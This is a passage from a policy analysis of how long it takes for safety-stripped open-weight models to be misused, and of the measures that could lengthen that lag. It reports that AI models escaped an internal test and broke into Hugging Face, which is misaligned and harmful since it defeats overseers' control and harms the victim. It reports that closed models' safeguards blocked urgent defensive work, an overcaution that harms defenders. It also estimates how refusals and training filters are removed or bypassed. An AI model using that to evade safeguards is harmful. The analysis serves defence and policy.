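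If Saxe is right, the limit was the lack of a capable, unmonitored model, rather than ability or refusals alone. His argument best fits professional criminals and spies, who have methods worth protecting and can obtain the eight data-centre processors that he says GLM-5.2 needs. It fits the unskilled offenders less well. Amazon's attackers left their plans and stolen passwords unencrypted on a public server, and the owners of 832 banned accounts used Claude despite the risk. Abliteration.ai was selling a stripped GLM-5.3 by the end of August 2026, so part of the supply that Saxe predicted arrived, although the company operated openly. A recorded wave of attacks using such services would support his view more strongly.

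Evidence that does not depend on a provider's records deserves more weight. Amazon found the firewall campaign through the attackers' exposed server, which could equally have revealed a local model but instead showed that they used commercial services. The forum study could also have found widespread enthusiasm for stripped models, but it found complaints. Exposed servers over-represent careless attackers and forums over-represent talkative ones, but beginners are probably more likely than professionals to be either. This evidence is therefore more useful for judging unskilled misuse than for judging the whole threat.

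The likely limit differs by type of harm, and for some harms it is neither of the two main candidates.

| Type of harm | Likely limiting factor for unskilled people | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Ease of use | Moderate: images were on sale before mainstream tools made them easy to produce, but there are few dated points |
| Fraud and spam | Neither; finding victims, avoiding detection and competing with other offenders | Moderate for activity on open forums; weak for organised fraud groups |
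| Common malware | Ability of the user and model together, although ready-made tools reduce the need for AI | Moderate up to early 2026, with Anthropic's ransomware seller as an exception |
| Attacks on weakly protected networks | Mainly access to an able agent; closed services already provide it | Moderate: one well-documented campaign and many banned accounts |
| Attacks on well-protected networks | Ability | Moderate: Amazon's attackers failed repeatedly, but stronger models have appeared since |
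| Terrorist propaganda and planning | Unclear; refusals often do not prevent help | Weak: the tracker's totals do not identify refusals or types of model |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Ability, including practical skill | Moderate for the models of 2025, from trials of related laboratory work; weak for newer models |

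## Measures that could lengthen the lag

Developers, hosting websites and lawmakers can each act at a different step between the training of a model and its misuse. How much time they gain depends on the fastest route to misuse that remains open. They cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, so new measures matter most for abilities that open models don't yet have, such as breaking into well-protected networks or guiding a beginner through laboratory work.

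The table gives rough estimates for such an ability, counted from the day an open-weight model with that ability would otherwise have come out.

| Measure | Delay for a skilled person | Delay for an unskilled person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained to resist removal | Minutes to days | Hours to days | Several studies, mostly of small models |
| Filtering the training data | At least hours of computing, plus the time to collect specialist text | Unknown; lasts until somebody retrains the model and publishes it | One detailed study of small models, in biology |
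| Holding back the weights for two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks | One case |
| Removing copies from one website | Almost none | Hours or days for popular models | Cases involving image models |
| Closing every service that hosts the largest stripped models | None for someone with a large server | Two to eight months | Inferred from how far home hardware trails |

### Leaving the knowledge out of the model

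Developers can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data before pre-training, so that the finished model never learns the subject. Removing the model's refusals does not supply the missing knowledge. The model will then answer questions on the subject, but it knows little about it and may make things up. To make it useful, a producer has to teach it the subject, which the automated tools for removing refusals do not help with and which takes specialist documents and enough expertise to choose them.

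The most detailed test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They filtered out text relevant to biological weapons, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text (a step is one adjustment of the parameters after processing a batch of examples), and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. Casper says in a talk on this research, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that the best safeguards added after pre-training usually withstand a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at most.

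Both figures represent little computing time. By a standard rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours on one modern data-centre processor. Two hundred steps of the same size would take about ten minutes. The nine hours are a minimum, because the models were still resistant at that point. Collecting the text probably takes much longer than the training, since 300 million tokens equal more than 2,000 books.

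An unskilled person cannot retrain the model and has to wait until a skilled person does so and publishes the result. One such release ends the delay for everyone, but fewer people may be willing to train a model on weapons material than to remove refusals, because the harmful purpose is more obvious. Websites also have clearer grounds for removing such a model. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that hosts can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes".

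Filtering takes little computing power but is hard to do well. Casper and colleagues report that the method in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. When OpenAI's researchers examined filtering for gpt-oss, they found it ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why only some attempts work.

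Casper and colleagues conclude that the effects of filtering training data last best when the filter covers a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering does not reliably stop a model from acquiring narrower kinds of knowledge, or tendencies such as writing abusive text. Cyber security is difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless documents, and nobody can yet predict when this will happen.

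Another limit of filtering pre-training data is that a model can also gain hacking skills in later training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on one test of building exploits, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A filter on the pre-training data would not have prevented that gain unless it had removed knowledge that the later training built on. For cyberattacks, limiting which tasks a model practises after pre-training may be more useful than filtering.

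### Supplying the missing knowledge

The main objection to filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information provided in the prompt, for instance by a search tool.

How much this weakens the protection depends on the user. An expert who already has the right papers can give them to the model, but experts need the model least. A beginner may not know which papers to look for, but an agent with a search tool can look for them. The computer-based biology trial suggested that part of a model's help may be finding the right source, and a filtered model that searches well could still do that.

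Filtering the training data should still limit what a model can do with a source it looks up, since a model that has never learned a field will be worse at noticing an error in a procedure or explaining why it failed. A user who depends on searches also loses some privacy, because the search company may keep a record. Filtering therefore protects most against a beginner running a model offline, and least against an expert or an agent with full internet access.

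### Making refusals harder to remove

Removing a model's safety training can be expensive but still quick. Repeating Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 would take a server with eight processors more than eleven days, but a producer can rent more processors and finish sooner. Abliteration.ai was selling its own version within about three days.

Raising the cost of removing safety training mainly reduces the number of people who try, and an unskilled user needs only one of them to succeed. Casper describes progress on tamper-resistant training as very limited, though he expects better methods soon. A method that withstood months of skilled work would lengthen the wait for everyone who depends on stripped versions, but it would not delay tasks that open models rarely refuse.

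### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing a model, a developer can attack it to find out what a stripped version could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyber security. The retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI published gpt-oss after these tests.

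Testing a model with its safety training removed before release delays unskilled users only if the developer holds the model back after a bad result. It is still one of the few measures that can prevent a release rather than slow people down afterwards. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way, its researchers had far more skill and computing power than a hobbyist, so their result was a reasonable upper limit on what a hobbyist could have done with the model at the time. That limit becomes less reliable as people build better agents and tools around the same weights. Casper says few developers have adopted such tests and researchers have not agreed on the best ones.

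### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai said it would use the time to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company opened a website listing more than 2,400 software flaws that it says its models have found, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity. It also offered to use a GLM model to check the code of open-source projects for more flaws.

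Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. But Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

By 6 September, little more than a week after publication, the model card showed about 410,000 downloads and 37 compressed versions. It listed the model's scores for coding and cyber ability but no results from the safety assessments, so outsiders cannot tell from the card what Z.ai found during the two weeks or how much the company changed. The new safeguards do not seem to have delayed buyers of a stripped version by more than about three days.

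Outside evaluations came too late to influence the release. According to ITmedia, CAISI's assessment came on 17 September and Anthropic's on 29 September, roughly three and five weeks after the weights came out. CAISI finished assessing the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after its release. Two weeks would therefore be too short for a similar assessment begun on the day of the announcement. Evaluators can finish in time if they get the model earlier, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

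The delay held back some abilities more than others. It made little difference to finding known flaws, because Kimi K3's weights were already public and, by Z.ai's own figures, it scored 80.0 on a test of that skill, compared with 84.5 for GLM-5.3. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, however, GLM-5.3 trailed only two closed models among those Z.ai tested, so people did have to wait for that ability.

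Unlike the other measures, delaying a model's release slows experts and beginners equally. But a two-week delay is short compared with GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models on cyber tasks, which AISI put at four to seven months. Two weeks is enough time to repair some widely used programs, but not for every hospital or factory to install the repairs. A much longer delay would help hospitals and factories more, but the developer would lose customers, and the delay would achieve little once a rival had published an equally capable open model.

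Casper mentions a more lasting alternative, in which the developer publishes most of a model but keeps some of its layers on its own servers. Users could study and adapt the public part but would need the developer's service to run the whole model, so the developer could cut off anyone who misused it. Researchers still have to show that such a system can be secure, fast and competitive, and users would lose the privacy that attracts many of them to open models.

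### What hosting websites remove

Hugging Face's rules matter more than those of most websites because it hosts so many stripped models. The company appears not to treat removing a model's refusals as a breach of its rules in itself. ThreatDown found that models that their publishers had labelled with words such as "abliterated" and "uncensored" were downloaded 22 million times from the site in 30 days. Publishers added 75 such models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026.

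Hugging Face has enforced its policies unevenly, even against models with an obviously harmful purpose. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company was hosting models designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, in clear breach of those policies. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the models' addresses, the company removed some but not all of them.

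When one website bans models, users can also move them to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreate real people's likenesses after payment companies pressured it. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban may have delayed some people, but a large part of the collection remained public.

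Small stripped language models would probably survive a ban in the same way. A compressed model with eight billion parameters fits on a cheap memory stick, and anyone with the automated tool can make another from the official weights. The tool's developer told WXXI News that he is working to keep it available even if platforms such as Hugging Face delete abliterated models. A ban would barely slow a skilled person, though a beginner might lose a few hours or days finding the new download site.

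Deleting stripped models from hosting sites should work better for the largest models than for smaller ones. Few people have the storage for a model the size of Kimi K3, and fewer still can produce or test a stripped version. If a host deleted a stripped version early, there might be no other public copy for some time.

A host would also have to find stripped models whose publishers do not disclose that they removed the safety training. Lin and colleagues' survey method could help, because it uses the models and datasets a model came from to infer whether it has been stripped. Publishers could respond by leaving out that information. Since Hugging Face holds the files, it could also test whether suspicious models refuse harmful requests, but testing thousands of new uploads would be expensive.

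### Whether a few redistributors are the narrowest point

Banning the three accounts that made about half of the compressed copies 10a Labs counted would be a poor way to interrupt the supply. Two of them also convert ordinary models, so a ban would inconvenience many people who have no interest in stripped ones. Other redistributors would soon replace the copies of popular models.

One of the three disappeared from Hugging Face, which could serve as a test, but nobody seems to have measured whether users waited longer for new models afterwards. Any delay probably affected mainly obscure models, which are the least likely to determine when an unskilled person can first use a new ability.

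Many applications that beginners use to run models on home computers rely on the same registry. If its operator refused stripped models, these users would have to find a suitable file elsewhere and load it themselves. Many would manage with a written guide, so the refusal would again lengthen the lag by hours or days.

For the largest models, closing every hosted service that runs them would lengthen the lag more than any measure aimed at copies on Hugging Face. A beginner with a home computer would then have to wait for a small model to catch up, which, by Epoch AI's older figures, happens two to eight months after a large open model arrives.

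Closing every hosted service is unrealistic, because an operator can rent machines in another country or resell a closed model, as Kriminal does. But a service is easier to stop than the spread of a model file, because it needs continuous access to powerful processors, a way to take payment and a public address, while someone uploading a file needs to succeed only once. Targeting services would also spare researchers who run stripped models on their own machines, but it would do little about fraud or image abuse, for which small models are already good enough.

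### Proposed law in the United States

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of stripped models hosted by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the Department of Homeland Security. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was frightened by how readily available the software was, WXXI News reports.

In July, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, by the commentator thezvi, the bill would write the approach of existing California and New York laws into federal law. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report on their models and disclose serious incidents. An official in the Department of Commerce would enforce the rules and gain a new power to order an emergency shutdown. States would permanently lose the power to make such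 rules. A full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI.

These duties fall on developers, so they would affect stripped models mainly by changing what developers publish. An emergency shutdown can stop a closed service within hours but cannot disable copies of a model on private computers. The bill would therefore do little to lengthen the lag after an open release, though it could prevent or postpone the release.

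People disagree about whether the bill should cover open models at all. One early critic accepted that it would not end open-weight development but objected that a regulator could later lower the thresholds. The commentator, who had not yet read the full bill, replied that no law can both guarantee everyone the right to publish any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse. That is logically correct, but it leaves open where the thresholds should be and who should be able to move them.

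The government was also considering curbs on some Chinese models. These could stop American companies from using or hosting the models, which would affect sellers such as Abliteration.ai, but individuals could still download the weights from websites abroad. Curbs based on a model's country of origin would also not cover stripped versions of American models, including gpt-oss and Llama.

A rule specifically for stripped models would probably lengthen the lag most if it applied to companies that sell access to them. It could require these companies to check customers' identities or to block requests for help with the most serious harms. Finding and prosecuting more than a thousand producers of stripped models, many of whom are hobbyists in other countries, would take much more effort and leave their existing models in circulation.

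### The case for leaving open models alone

In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, published a letter asking policymakers not to impose broad "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were among the signatories, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the list eventually grew to more than 70 companies. The signatories argue that open models make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers.

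An attack that month gave its supporters a vivid example. Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems with "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI to fend off autonomous*). When the company tried to use leading American models to help analyse the breach, their safeguards blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Several days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, which had escaped from an internal test.

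SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Nvidia and 36 other companies formed an alliance to share open models and defensive tools. Nvidia argues that defenders need systems they can inspect and run themselves, without depending on one supplier. Companies also have an economic reason to use open models. SAN reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase use Chinese ones, which cost 60 to 90 percent less to run than American alternatives.

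The attack is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders when they urgently need help, but Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it, so the case doesn't show that defenders need stripped models. Closed providers could also meet some of this need by approving security teams in advance, although a small company might not have approval when an attack begins. The fact that GLM-5.2 will do security work helps attackers as well as defenders.

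Anthropic was the only major frontier AI company that did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open models and considers those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and doubts that openness generally favours defenders. He argues that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while preparing a defence would take years. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the processors that run open models and Anthropic sells a closed one.

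Amodei's distinction between cyber security and biology is more convincing than either general claim. Early access to a capable model can help cyber defenders a great deal, because a software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of customers in days, whereas vaccines can't be distributed that quickly. The case for openness is therefore stronger for cyber tools than for detailed biological knowledge. Filtering also works better in biology than in cyber security.

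### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge such disputes in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They focus on an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An assessment should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences without open models, and present evidence of what open models add. It should also consider how easily defences can adapt, and state its assumptions. They found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

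How much a stripped model adds varies a great deal between harms. It adds little for a fraudster who wants polite emails, because ordinary chatbots write them too. It adds much more for people who make sexual images of children. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that these offenders prefer open models because they can use them offline, with little chance of detection. GLM-5.3 falls between these cases. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a US government estimate that American models were about four months ahead of it on cyber tasks. But the developers of the American models can monitor and ban users, so a private copy of GLM-5.3 still gives an attacker something new.

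The test also depends on what counts as already available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with other open models and found little added risk. If every developer does the same, each new model can pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total risk rises considerably. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what beginners could do before capable open models existed, would reveal that rise.

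A developer gains the public no time by withholding a model when an equally capable one is already available, so a company deciding about one release can reasonably compare its model with existing open models. A government that can set rules for many developers also needs to compare models with a fixed starting point, because it can affect the whole series of releases.
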